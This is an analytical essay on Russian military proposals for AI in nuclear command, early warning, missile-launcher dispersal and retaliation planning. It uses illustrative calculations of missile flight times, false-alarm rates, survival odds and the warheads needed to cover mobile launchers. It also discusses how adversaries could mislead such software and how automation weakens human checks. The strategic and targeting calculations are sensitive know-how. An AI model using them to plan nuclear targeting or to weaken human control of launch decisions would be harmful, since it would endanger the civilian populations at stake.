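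Self-learning also undermines testing, because a program that rewrites itself after passing its acceptance tests, unlike a fixed program, needs new tests. Engineers can avoid this by training a neural network, testing it and then locking it, but a locked network no longer adapts and would hardly count as AI by Burenok's definition. He ends his article by warning that designers who let a system change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path". *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a Russian university article, makes the same objection, arguing that going beyond clearly understood algorithms is dangerous in itself because a single bad decision may do too much harm.

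### Software for the headquarters

Burenok was one of several authors who wrote on the subject in *Voennaya Mysl*. Maslennikov and co-authors had written on intellectualisation in the July 2020 issue. In January 2021 Colonel General Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff Academy, called for self-learning AI in everything from intelligence and weapons management to strategic forecasting and decision-making. His programme, too, is for the armed forces as a whole, though he mentions operations by the strategic deterrent forces among the forms of war that AI is helping to bring about.

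The May 2022 issue had an article by Kozichev, Sukhorutchenko and Kargin on a unified information space, an idea with a long history in several armies. The term generally means that all headquarters draw on one shared pool of data in common formats. Without one, a division may record a launcher's position in one coordinate system and its supply depot in another, and an officer has to convert and retype the figures. A unified space automates the exchange and matching of data but doesn't change who makes the decisions.

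A shared data pool suits AI, which needs large amounts of data in a consistent form. In nuclear command, however, a false record in the pool would give every headquarters the same false picture, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The wider armed forces may be moving away from the idea. According to CSIS, pressure from the war in Ukraine has led Russia to stop prioritizing a single, comprehensive automated command architecture.

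Yampolsky (2019), in *Концептуальный подход к совершенствованию деятельности органов военного управления*, proposes a more modest intelligent system, with a knowledge base and a database, that would draft plans, orders, reports and guidance for military headquarters in general. An officer would still have to check and sign each draft, and how much judgement he exercises would depend on how carefully he reads it. He could sign a generated plan without noticing a wrong assumption that he would have had to think about at least once if he had written the plan himself.

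In the April 2023 issue of *Voennaya Mysl*, Gnilomedov wrote about decision support for monitoring the military-political situation. Burenok had put a very similar problem at the top of his list of unsolved problems: how to collect and formalise political, military and psychological knowledge so that a machine can identify threats. Such software could influence nuclear command quite early in a crisis. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leadership would decide whether to put the forces on high alert by analysing the situation, and could issue the preliminary command on the same basis, before any warning of an attack. A program that exaggerates the enemy's hostility could therefore bring Russia two steps closer to a launch without being connected to the combat control system.

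More recent articles tend to discuss the armed forces as a whole. Zatsarinny's *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* covers the training of specialists, American policy, and the problems that the military must solve before it can use AI. It does not identify which of those problems apply to nuclear command.

### Merging data

Stefanovich is more specific. Once the nuclear forces move to retaliation, he expects machine learning to support their commanders by merging data from different sources in real time, organising the movement of forces out of the way of enemy strikes, and optimising retaliation plans. He doesn't describe any software, so the calculations below are illustrations with invented numbers.

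Suppose a commander wants to know whether a certain launcher works, and 90% of the launchers in its regiment do. An automatic sensor reports a fault. The sensor catches 90% of real faults but gives a false alarm on 5% of working launchers. The probability of a fault is then 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or two in three. The crew then reports by radio that everything is fine. Crews say this about 95% of working launchers and 20% of faulty ones. This report multiplies the odds of a fault, which were 2 to 1, by 0.2 / 0.95, so the probability falls to about 30%.

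A program can do this calculation for hundreds of launchers every few seconds, which no duty shift could. The calculation assumes that the crew has checked the launcher independently. If the crew has only looked at a display that shows readings from the same sensor, the second report adds no information and the probability should not have changed.

### Choosing dispersal routes

The next use is moving launchers away from places the enemy can hit. The Defence Ministry says the newer combat control systems let mobile missiles manoeuvre without limits on distance and give a wider choice of patrol routes. Having more options makes the choice harder, which is an argument for using software to help commanders choose.

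A hypothetical garrison has three routes to hidden positions. There is a 30% chance that enemy warheads arrive half an hour after the order to move, and a 70% chance that they arrive after an hour. A launcher survives if it reaches its position in time and the enemy does not spot it on the way.

| Route | Travel time | Chance that the road is open | Chance that the enemy spots the launcher | Chance of survival |
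| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Open highway | 25 minutes | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| B. Forest track | 40 minutes | 100% | 10% | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% |
| C. Road over an old bridge | 20 minutes | 70% | 20% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |

For a single launcher, the forest track is slightly better. With three launchers, the best choice depends on the commander's goal. If all three take the forest track in one convoy, an average of 1.89 survive, but they survive or are lost together, with a 37% chance of losing all three. If each takes a different route, the average falls to 1.79, but the chance of losing all three drops to about 7%. A program set to maximise the average would select the convoy. For deterrence, separate routes are surely better, because they leave an enemy little hope of destroying all three launchers. Someone has to choose between these goals before the software runs, and that person may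 well be a programmer.

The program also does not account for the political effects of moving. Leaving the garrison an hour earlier would raise the forest track's figure to 90%, so a program based only on survival will nearly always recommend early dispersal. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the move to high alert, which includes sending out the mobile launchers, as potentially destabilising because the other side may read it as preparation for a strike. A commander who follows the program's advice at every stage of a crisis could worsen the danger he is trying to escape.

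Better information can greatly improve the result. For example, Russia's space surveillance system tracks foreign reconnaissance satellites. Kokoshin, secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1998, cites the view that its data could prompt extra concealment and movement of mobile missiles to get them clear of an enemy strike, in a 2024 article on strategic deterrence, *Вопросы стратегического ядерного и неядерного сдерживания в политике национальной безопасности России*. In the example above, suppose that no satellite will pass over the highway for the next half hour, so the risk of being spotted there falls from 40% to 5%. The highway then offers a 95% chance of survival and is easily the best route.

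### Optimising retaliation

After an attack destroys some missiles, the old plan for assigning missiles to targets no longer fits. Suppose two missiles are left. Missile X can reach both remaining targets, and missile Y can reach only the more important one. The best plan sends Y to the important target and X to the other, but an officer in a hurry might send X to the important target and leave Y with nothing to do. With twenty missiles and twenty targets there are about 2.4 billion billion possible pairings, but mathematicians solved this kind of problem in the 1950s, and an ordinary computer can find the best pairing almost instantly. Machine learning could help estimate the inputs, such as which missiles still work.

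"Best" is harder to define. The usual Russian standard is "unacceptable damage" to the aggressor, and Kokoshin agrees with the many specialists who say that it has no scientific measure. He prefers the 2010 Military Doctrine's term, which refers to an assigned level of damage, and wants researchers from several fields to work on the question. Until they answer it, an optimising program would be maximising an arbitrary number.

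The president would choose among the plans. The launch order contains a code for the chosen plan, so he presumably picks one from a short prepared list. Software that rebuilds the plans during a war would determine what is on that list, and he would have minutes to review it. The new plan must also reach the missiles, and Koval's exchange of employment plans and rapid retargeting would serve that purpose.

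Software for dispersal probably does more for stability than software for retaliation. Kokoshin quotes the weapons scientist Yuri Trutnev, who judged a retaliatory force by its total explosive power, the share that survives the enemy's first strike, and the share of survivors that gets through missile defences. If Russia had 1,000 warheads and 80% of those launched got through, launching on warning would deliver 800. If it waited and only 20% survived the first strike, 160 would arrive. If good dispersal raised survival to 60%, 480 would arrive. Waiting would then reduce the number arriving by 320 instead of 640, which would put the leadership under less pressure to act on radar data alone.

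### The fog of war

In his 2024 article, Kokoshin argues that the warning system should guarantee reliable data on the aggressor's actions "under any conditions", and that many kinds of strategic and operational intelligence should supplement it. The article does not discuss AI, although accounts of the Russian debate sometimes credit him with the hope that AI will reduce the fog of war, meaning a commander's uncertainty about what is happening.

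It is reasonable to hope that automation will reduce uncertainty caused by too much data and too little time, as in merging reports or checking satellite timetables. But the enemy deliberately creates much of the uncertainty in war. Tikhanychev (2024), in *Информатизация поля боя*, studies how to control an enemy by deliberately distorting information about one's own troops, their aims and the conditions in which they act. If Russian specialists think this works, they have to assume that adversaries will try it on them.

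In the route example, the forest track is the best route only while the chance of an early strike is below one in three. Without touching a launcher or breaking into a computer, an enemy could stage radio traffic and aircraft movements that raise the program's estimate of that chance from 30% to 40%. The forest track's figure would then fall to 54%, and the program would send the launcher onto the open highway. A human planner could be fooled too, but he might wonder why the enemy's activity was so conspicuous.

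Predictability is another weakness. If the program always picks the route with the highest score, an enemy who has a copy of it, or has observed Russian exercises for long enough, knows which road to watch. Assuming that a launcher on a watched road is lost, the forest track's 63% then falls to zero. If the program instead picks one of the three routes at random, the launcher survives about 39% of the time even when the enemy watches the forest track. In return, the commander has to accept that the software will often recommend a route that looks slightly worse on the screen, and that chance is the only reason for the choice.

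How much AI can reduce a commander's uncertainty probably depends on who controls the source of the data. Kokoshin's satellites are a favourable case because their orbits follow from physics, Russian radars measure them directly, and the enemy can change them only by spending fuel, although it can add cheap satellites until the gaps in coverage disappear. Political monitoring is close to the opposite, because the other side produces the speeches, press reports and visible troop movements being monitored, partly with Russian analysts in mind. More computing power does not help much there, because the program would also be processing more planted material.

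## Assessing a missile attack at machine speed

A missile in flight is much harder to fake than a speech or a troop movement, but it leaves the other side only minutes to react. The Bavarian research institute bidt explains in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* that nuclear powers built computerised warning systems so that they could fire before the enemy's missiles landed. How much artificial intelligence could help depends on what takes up the few minutes available.

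### The warning-time budget

Once a missile's engines stop, gravity determines most of its path, so Kepler's laws give a good estimate of the flight time. Let Φ be the angle between the launch point and the target, measured at the centre of the Earth. The path that needs the least speed is part of an ellipse with eccentricity *e* = cos(Φ/2) / (1 + sin(Φ/2)) and semi-major axis *a* = *R*(1 + sin(Φ/2)) / 2, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The flight time is

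*t* = 2 √(*a*³/μ) × (arccos *e* + *e* √(1 − *e*²)),

where μ, about 398,600 km³/s², is the strength of the Earth's gravity.

By this calculation, an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to fly 9,000 km, roughly the distance from the American missile fields to Moscow, and a submarine missile fired from 2,500 km away takes 13 minutes. A flatter path, which leaves the surface at 15 degrees instead of 39, cuts the submarine missile's flight to about 8 minutes but requires 18% more speed. Real flights take a minute or two longer because a missile needs time to accelerate.

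The warning radars need a direct line of sight, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile until it has climbed high enough. An American missile heading for Moscow might pass over the radar site at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, some 1,400 km north of Moscow. It would rise above that radar's horizon about 13 minutes after launch, when it was more than 4,000 km away. The submarine missile would come into view about two minutes after launch.

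Russia has not published how long the other steps take, so the table uses assumed times: one minute to compute a track and a landing point, two for the duty shift to check the result and reach the president, and four to code, send and verify an order and launch Russia's missiles. The one minute between the attacker's launch and the satellite alarm is also an assumption.

| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile | Submarine missile, flatter path |
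| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 | 13 | 8 |
| Launch to first radar contact | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Track, check, order and launch | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the president if he waits for radar | 10 | 4 | None |
| Left for the president if he acts on satellites alone | 22 | 5 | None |

Ryabikhin writes that satellites pinpoint a launch only about a minute earlier than radars do. That fits a missile launched from a submarine close to Russia, but it can't be right for missiles launched from the American interior, where satellites are about 12 minutes ahead of radars.

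Those 12 minutes may not always be available. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on the Russian arsenal, runs the website Russian strategic nuclear forces. According to its page *Early warning*, the present system can probably watch all likely launch areas continuously with four satellites, but would probably need ten for reliable detection. In late December 2025, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system*, Podvig found only one satellite without clear signs of failure. A few days later, in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he acknowledged that he might have dismissed the others too early. He had judged the satellites by how closely they kept to their orbits. The previous generation had to keep to them closely because it looked for missiles against the background of space, but the new satellites can apparently look straight down, so they can drift more.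 He now counts four that may be working.

Podvig adds that losing the satellites would not necessarily be cause for alarm, since Russia relies on them less than the United States does. In *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026*, he also writes that it is unclear whether the old radar at Olenegorsk still operates. The latest public image of its replacement, from 2021, shows a largely complete building.

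Faster software can do little to shorten most of this timeline. A neural network has nothing to analyse while the missile is below the horizon. At best it could save the three minutes of tracking and checking, and it could save the last two only by removing the duty shift. Saving all three would give the president 13 minutes instead of 10 against an intercontinental missile, and seven instead of four against a submarine-launched one. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for submarine-launched missiles.

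This matters only if the leadership would actually launch on warning. Official policy allows it, but Podvig appears sceptical about the history, judging by the title of his 2019 blog post on the question, which ends "The Soviet Union didn't".

### Zhuravlev's case for neural networks

Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues more from the volume of data than from the shortage of time. According to Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network, he believes people can no longer process the amount of imagery that modern radars produce and wants neural networks to do it, because they are fast enough to give commanders a reliable picture of the airspace.

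The premise is surely correct. If a radar checks ten million combinations of direction and distance every second, and noise has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a blip in each, the radar will show ten false blips a second, or 864,000 a day, which is more than any duty shift could inspect.

A duty shift does not have to separate real objects from noise by hand. A fixed algorithm can remove nearly all the noise by discarding any blip that does not reappear a moment later where a real object would have moved. Ryabikhin lists "maximum automation" of message generation among the founding principles of the Russian warning system, which began operating in 1970. Zhuravlev's networks would therefore mostly replace older software, so it is more useful to compare them with that software.

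A network might do better at classification, meaning deciding what kind of object a track represents. It could work roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary signal processing turns the echoes into positions and speeds, and links them into a track.
2. The program extracts features from the track, such as altitude, acceleration, the strength of the echo, and how regularly that strength rises and falls as the object tumbles.
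3. The network combines the features, using weights that it learned from labelled examples, and gives each class a score.
4. A final formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

Suppose the scores are 4 for a warhead, 2 for a decoy and 1 for a spent rocket stage. The usual formula divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials, which gives 84%, 11% and 4%.

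If the network has only these three classes, the last step makes their probabilities add up to 100% even when the object belongs to none of them, which is a well-known weakness. An unfamiliar object that looks a little like a warhead might score 3, 0 and 0, and the network would then report a warhead with 91% probability. Engineers can add a class for unknown objects, but they have to train the network on examples of it, and the network may still misclassify objects that nobody thought to include.

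Ryabikhin gives a real example of an unforeseen input. He writes that the sun behaves differently at different times and that "our algorithm struggled with that for some time". A network trained on years of recordings might have coped better, because each day's recording would add new examples of the sun's behavior.

Russia can record test launches, but not hundreds of real warheads and decoys arriving together, so developers would have to rely on simulation to train a system to assess an attack. Published Russian work on related problems already depends on simulation. Klimov and Semenov, who work at a Defence Ministry institute, describe a neural network that helps to recognise how a foreign radar satellite is observing the ground in *Методика регистрации и идентификации радиолокационных сигналов* (2021). They trained the network on prior data about the signals and on laboratory simulations.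 Tonkikh, in *Application of neural network technologies for recognizing distributed objects in radar images*, argues that training such networks requires mathematically modelled images.

The alternative is to use data from other sources. Because few labelled radar datasets exist, Pavlov, Belov and colleagues tested whether ordinary photographs could be used in place of radar images, in *Application of convolutional neural networks trained on optical images for object detection*. They note that the two kinds of image differ significantly.

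The work closest to the air-defence forces is by Bogdanov, Petrov and colleagues (2022), who teach at the aerospace defence academy in Tver. *Synthesis of Optimal Algorithm of Recognition Numerical Model of Group Air Target* combines a neural network with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's motion from noisy measurements, to recognise groups of jet aircraft. Neither this paper nor the others are about warheads. Aircraft are a much easier subject, because a radar crew can watch friendly ones every day and label the recordings correctly.

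A network can also learn a false rule from a simulation. If the simulated decoys always tumble and the simulated warheads never do, the network will probably learn that tumbling objects are harmless. It will then perform very well on further simulated attacks, but an enemy could defeat it with decoys that spin steadily, and it could miss a real warhead that wobbles. In an expert system, the rule about tumbling would at least be written out for an engineer to question, whereas a network spreads it over thousands of weights.

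Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, list the same weaknesses for military AI in general: bias, brittleness and a lack of transparency. They warn that these, together with automation bias, could lead to misidentified threats and unintended escalation.

### Scale, source and intent

Stefanovich would give software a more ambitious task. He sees threat assessment and damage prediction as the main purposes of AI in early warning, and he expects it to help establish the scale of an attack, its source and its possible intentions. (He also wants it to help prepare a response, which is a matter of retaliation planning.)

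Estimating the scale of an attack partly means counting warheads. Ten missiles might release thirty warheads and a hundred decoys, so the count depends on the classifier described above to tell them apart. Using satellites to count launches gives a rougher but more reliable figure, because a decoy does not have its own booster.

The source is easier to identify, at least for land-based missiles. A computer can trace a missile's track back to its launch point by calculating the effect of gravity in reverse, then compare that point with the known positions of silos. For a missile launched from a submarine, the launch point is a patch of ocean. If American, British and French submarines could all be there, the launch point does not identify which country fired the missile.

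Predicting where a missile will land requires precision but not machine learning. At the start of a 9,000 km flight, an error of one metre per second in the missile's measured speed shifts the predicted landing point by about 5 km. Radar data of that quality are enough to distinguish an attack on Moscow from one on a missile division in Siberia, but perhaps not an attack on a command post from one on the town next to it. The error shrinks as the radar collects more measurements, and the prediction can be checked once the warhead lands.

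Intent cannot be calculated from a missile's track, because the same track could come from a deliberate strike, an unauthorised launch, a technical fault or a test that went wrong. Ryabikhin argues that even a single warhead landing would not justify a massive retaliatory strike, because the launch might have been a mistake or a terrorist act. He cites the 2018 NATO air drills in Estonia, during which a jet accidentally fired a missile, as a reminder that exercises can go wrong.

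Software could infer intent only by combining the missile's track with assumptions about the attacker. Suppose that 90% of accidents would involve exactly one missile, but only 2% of deliberate attacks would. Seeing one missile then divides the odds of a deliberate attack by 45. If a severe crisis had made a deliberate attack ten times as likely as an accident beforehand, its probability falls to 18%. If it had been a tenth as likely, its probability falls to 0.2%. The same radar data therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of about 80.

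The crisis estimate might come from political monitoring software, which an enemy can deliberately mislead. Someone would have to guess the 90% and the 2%, since no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, on purpose or by accident. For the same reason, a network that learns from labelled examples would have no examples of intent to learn from. It could still produce a percentage, which would look the same on a commander's screen as the percentage for the landing point.

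Stefanovich writes that people will remain in the process, but that officers may come to form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. He finds this much more threatening than a machine that launches by itself. The danger seems greatest for intent, because officers can check a trajectory with another radar but have no measurement against which to check an estimate of intent.

### Where practitioners keep a person

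According to Shakirov, Yury Anoshko, the head of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts AI for mathematical work and for diagnosing faults in radar stations. But Anoshko believes people must still make the decisions based on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He mentioned the film *Terminator* as a warning.

Diagnosing radar faults is a sensible first use of AI. A radar station has thousands of transmitting and receiving modules, which fail often enough to provide training data. A wrong diagnosis usually sends an engineer on a wasted trip, although it could also take a working radar out of service when it is needed.

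The designers of the Soviet system were less cautious than Anoshko. Ryabikhin recounts that they first planned two channels for the warning satellites, an automatic one and a visual one in which an operator would watch and judge, but later dropped the visual channel. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals write the algorithm, test it repeatedly and keep improving it, while an operator has less training and his work depends on his emotional state.

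According to Ryabikhin, the present system moves from one threat level to the next automatically. The operator then reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out. He can argue that the warning is mistaken or unimportant and that the system should block it from going further. This gives him less control than a right to approve each warning in advance, because the warning continues if he is unsure or slow.

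The threat level could matter a great deal if the Soviet lock that blocked launch codes until a "missile attack" signal arrived still exists, and if that signal is automatic. A false alarm would then open the lock without anyone deciding to, although the president would still have to give the launch order.

Colonel Sergey Suchkov, who heads the main missile attack warning centre, describes a larger role for people. In his account in Shakirov's survey, mentioned earlier, officers judged whether an automatically detected North Korean launch in March 2022 was valid. Air Recognition's *Russia missile attack early warning system to get new-generation radars by 2030* (2021) reports his plans for new and upgraded radars.

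Suchkov's and Ryabikhin's accounts may both be accurate. The automatic message could go out at once and the officers' considered judgement follow later, or a single missile that threatens nobody in Russia may never trigger the automatic levels. Either way, Suchkov's example does not show that the leadership would wait for the officers' judgement in a large attack.

North Korea made several launches that month. INDOPACOM (2022), the American command for the region, condemned one on 5 March, and DW's *North Korea projectile launch likely 'failed,' Seoul says* (2022) reported another on the 16th. The most likely candidate is the intercontinental missile of late March, which according to the United Nations (2022) reached an altitude of around 6,200 km and fell into the sea 1,090 km from its launch point. The nearest radar on Podvig's list, at Mishelevka in Siberia, is about 2,300 km from Pyongyang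 and cannot detect a missile over Pyongyang below about 430 km, so it would have missed a launch that failed early.

If it was the late March missile, the officers had an unusually easy case. A flight that high lasts about 67 minutes, calculated from the same laws that put an American missile's flight at 30 minutes. There was only one missile, it went almost straight up, and its track soon showed that it would not reach Russia's main cities or missile bases. The episode is good evidence that the centre has a procedure for human validation, but it provides little evidence of how that procedure would work if officers had four minutes to assess 200 tracks.

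People have even less time in missile defence, but Russia keeps a person in the process there too. The Don-2N radar north of Moscow contributes to early warning and guides the interceptors that defend the capital. Shakirov reports that it can track more than a hundred complex ballistic targets automatically, but that an operator has to press a button to launch the interceptors.

A warhead at the end of a 9,000 km flight travels at about 7 km per second, so it covers its last 1,000 km in under two and a half minutes. With a hundred targets, an operator would have less than a second and a half for each. He therefore cannot be choosing them one by one, and the button probably gives the computer general permission to carry out its plan. The computer would have to choose which targets to engage, since only 68 interceptors remain, all short-range, according to Podvig's *Early warning*. With two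 assigned to each target, it could engage 34 and would have to let the others through.

In Russian terms, the system is therefore automated but not automatic. The operator can usefully stop the system from launching interceptors at a satellite or a meteor, but can hardly check whether the computer has picked the right 34 targets.

### What an alarm is worth

The value of any of these human checks depends on what share of the machine's alarms are false. As with the guard robots, real attacks are so rare that most alarms may be false. The numbers below illustrate this and do not describe any real sensor.

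Suppose that one in a million of the events a sensor observes is an attack, and the rest are harmless events such as satellite launches, meteors and reflections. The sensor flags 99.9% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. In a billion events, it would flag 999 of the 1,000 attacks and about a million harmless events, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be attacks.

A second sensor of the same quality examines the same events. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms 998 of the 999 real attacks but only about 1,000 of the false alarms. When both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50%. A third independent alarm would raise it to 99.9%.

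An imperfect program can still help here. Suppose a separate program examines each alarm from a single sensor, passes 99% of the real attacks and rejects 90% of the false alarms. The chance that an alarm that passes is real rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the president hears a tenth as many false alarms. This may be the most attractive use of AI in early warning, and it supports Messmer's argument in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that the technology could help prevent escalation if people understood its risks better.

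How much a second alarm helps depends heavily on whether the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that is certain to trigger the second sensor too, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of an attack when both sensors raise the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |
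| 100% | 0.1% |

A second alarm loses most of its benefit if just one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both alarms, and all of it if every false alarm does.

Two radars that run the same trained network have an obvious common cause of error, even if they stand 3,000 km apart. If one misidentifies an object as a warhead, the other probably will too. The same can happen with two different networks if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Buying a second network from another firm is therefore not enough to prevent shared errors if the Defence Ministry supplies both firms with the training data.

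Sharing data also makes the two warning sources less independent. The satellites send their information to two regional centres, which process it and pass it on to the command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow. If a program there merged satellite and radar data before each had been assessed separately, a false satellite signal could make it classify a faint radar echo as a missile. The commander might then believe that two sensors had independently detected an attack, when the radar result depended on the satellite's error.

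Some Russian designers of air surveillance systems favour merging more radar data. Khomyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Когнитивные региональные системы контроля воздушного пространства*, propose a unified radar field that integrates AI. A merged picture is better for following a drone from one radar to the next, but separate assessments would be safer for confirming a nuclear attack. Dyukov, Kazantsev and colleagues (2023), some of whom work for two companies involved in Russian warning systems, study how to choose a mix of sensor types that minimises risk in *Оптимизация функционала риска*. Their work concerns air vehicles, but mixing sensor types also makes the sensors less likely to share the same errors.

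A cyberattack could deliberately make several programs raise matching false alarms by altering the data before it reaches them. Ryabikhin thinks the nuclear command system is secure because it has no connection to the Internet, but he calls the warning system "quite open to cyber-attack".

The duty officer's assessment is not independent of the software's either if he studies only the missile parameters that the software has just classified. His assessment adds more if he has information that the software lacks, such as a notice that a neighbouring country planned a test that morning.

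The best protection against false alarms is probably the oldest, the separate layers of satellites and radars that Podvig described in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). Few natural causes would trigger a false alarm in both a heat sensor and a radar. But radar could confirm a satellite's warning of an American land-based missile only about 12 minutes later. A second satellite running the same software could confirm it within seconds, but that would be much weaker evidence because both satellites could make the same error.

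## The 2023 Voennaya Mysl article on artificial intelligence and deterrence

Most of the proposals covered so far concern how Russian forces could use artificial intelligence. Some Russian authors worry more about the threat an opponent's AI could pose to those forces, and conclude that Russia needs more AI of its own. "Technological Developments in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence of a Potential Aggressor", a 14-page article by A.A. Protasov, A.V. Shirmanov and S.I. Radomanov in the November 2023 issue of *Voennaya Mysl*, appears from its title to take this view.

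Puranen and Kukkola cite the article, along with five other works, for the view that AI strengthens a state's armed forces overall and lets the state exploit its competitors' weaknesses in peace and war. The other five include a newspaper article about the Dead Hand and a magazine piece claiming that a "brain attack" works better than a nuclear one. Because the citation covers such a mixed group, it is weak evidence of what any one author argues, and it does not establish which foreign programmes Protasov's team discusses or what the team recommends.

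Protasov is a reserve colonel, according to Massicot's *Lengthening the bridge* (2021), a review of Russian military articles for the NATO Defense College. In 2019 he wrote about strategic deterrence with another reserve colonel, S. Kreidin, and Major General A. Sterlin, whom Massicot describes as head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate. That directorate plans Russia's wars, so Protasov has had at least one co-author close to the planning.

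### Absolute stability or an illusion of superiority

Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network reports that Defence Ministry researchers led by Protasov foresee two possible outcomes as AI becomes part of deterrence. In one, deterrence becomes "universal" and strategic stability absolute. In the other, a country wrongly comes to believe it has assured superiority, and the risk of unintended escalation rises.

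This pair of outcomes is probably not the thesis of the 2023 article, given the dates. Shakirov's survey came out on 13 November 2023, in the same month as the journal issue, and he must have finished writing it some time before. He may have seen the article early, but he more probably drew on an older one. The 2019 article is a candidate, but Massicot summarises it as an argument about missiles and missile defence and mentions neither outcome. The source may well be another article published between 2019 and 2023.

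Absolute stability could come about if AI improved warning, communications and dispersal on both sides so much that heavy retaliation was certain, and each side's leaders knew it. A country gains from striking first only if it expects to destroy most of the enemy's missiles or intercept the rest in flight, so neither side would then have a reason to strike first, even in a severe crisis.

"Universal" may also refer to the range of conflicts that deterrence covers. Protasov and his 2019 co-authors suggested treating nuclear weapons, strategic non-nuclear weapons and ordinary forces as one centrally managed pool for global, regional and local tasks. Software would help allocate such a pool, but this link between the two texts is a guess.

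Two objections apply whatever the word means. The first is that each side has to know that the other's missiles will survive, but Russia's mobile launchers survive because nobody knows where they are. The New START treaty allowed for both, because American inspectors counted Russian missiles at their bases but did not follow the launchers on patrol. Better sensors make this harder, because a system that can count hidden launchers can probably also target them. The second objection is that smaller wars become more attractive if nobody fears that a war will turn nuclear. This argument is older than AI, and political scientists usually credit it to Glenn Snyder.

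A hypothetical example shows how the worse outcome could happen. Suppose Russia has 100 mobile launchers on patrol, each carrying four warheads, and the United States has software for finding them and a missile defence that can stop 20 warheads. In American exercises the software finds 98% of the launchers, so planners expect two to survive with eight warheads, which the defence could stop. In a real war, decoys and camouflage nets cut the share it finds to 80%. Twenty launchers then survive with 80 warheads, and 60 get through.

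An American president might threaten Russia much more freely in a crisis if they believed the exercises than if they knew the true figure. Russia could correct the mistake only by showing how it hides its launchers, which would bring the true figure closer to 98%. Russian planners can also overestimate their own systems, and both sides can make this mistake at once.

The two outcomes leave out a third possibility, that American superiority is real. If the software does find 98% of the launchers in wartime, Russia loses almost all its ability to retaliate. Other Russian authors take this possibility very seriously. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors see AI as making disarming strikes and strikes that kill the leadership realistic, which would undermine the basis of nuclear deterrence. The case for matching American AI depends mostly on this third possibility.

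### What Russian authors see in American programmes

Russian lists of what affects strategic stability go back to a joint Soviet-American statement of 1990. According to Shakirov, authors later added fast conventional strikes and cyberweapons, and added AI only in the late 2010s. The newer fears often build on older ones. For example, Russia worried about cruise missiles before anyone proposed giving them AI, and some specialists now worry about swarms of American cruise missiles that would use AI to fly extremely low, regroup in flight and attack Russia's nuclear forces.

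Vadim Kozyulin, an arms control specialist, warned in 2018 that AI could blur the line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. Countries might use nuclear weapons for tactical missions and non-nuclear ones for strategic missions. In the 2019 article, Protasov and his co-authors expect a similar change but see it as an opportunity for Russia as well as a threat. They foresee a "unified strategic operation" in which the division of tasks between nuclear and conventional forces disappears.

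Russian authors also compare the United States and Russia directly. One article in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a collection of translated Russian military journal articles from the American research organisation CNA, surveys military AI in both countries. Shakirov reports that Russian authors often describe military AI as a race between the United States and China, and argue that Russia must take "mirror measures" to keep the United States from achieving military dominance. If that description is accurate, Russia would be trying to match the United States while behind both countries.

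Estimates of how much AI improves a weapon vary widely. Massicot notes a claim by Russian leaders that AI will make reconnaissance and strikes 2.5 times as efficient and double their accuracy. Puranen and Kukkola find authors who expect weapons to become five to fifteen times as effective. The upper figure cannot hold for every weapon, because one that already succeeds one time in ten can improve at most tenfold. Authors who expect such gains for Russia presumably expect the Americans to achieve them too, and so see a correspondingly large threat.

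Most of these fears concern American weapons and sensors. Official American policy on nuclear command gives Russian authors much less to match. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A sceptical Russian officer could reply that nobody in Moscow can verify this, and that a staff officer in the loop may only be passing on a program's output. Both objections are fair, but neither is evidence that the United States is automating launch decisions.

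### The case for matching, step by step

The argument for more automation in Russian command can be put together from these authors as a chain:

1. An opponent's AI makes it easier to find and destroy Russian launchers and command posts.
2. Fewer launchers survive and fewer orders get through, so retaliation becomes less certain.
3. An uncertain deterrent invites attack, so Russia must match the opponent's AI.
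4. Matching it means automating more of Russian command.

This is a reconstruction, and Protasov may not accept every step.

In principle, AI could help an attacker find nuclear launchers. Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary's AI could weaken a country's confidence that it can retaliate if it could reliably locate submarines underwater. How much AI contributes depends on what else the attacker has. For example, a mobile launcher may drive away between the moment a satellite photographs it and the moment a warhead arrives. The last column shows how many warheads would cover the whole area where the launcher might be, assuming that it travels at 40 km/h in any direction and that a warhead destroys it within 3 km.

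| Attacker's equipment | Age of the image | Analysis | Missile flight | Distance driven | Warheads needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human analysts, distant missiles | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 120 km | 1,600 |
| AI, distant missiles | 30 minutes | Seconds | 30 minutes | 40 km | About 180 |
| AI, more satellites, nearby missiles | 5 minutes | Seconds | 10 minutes | 10 km | About 11 |

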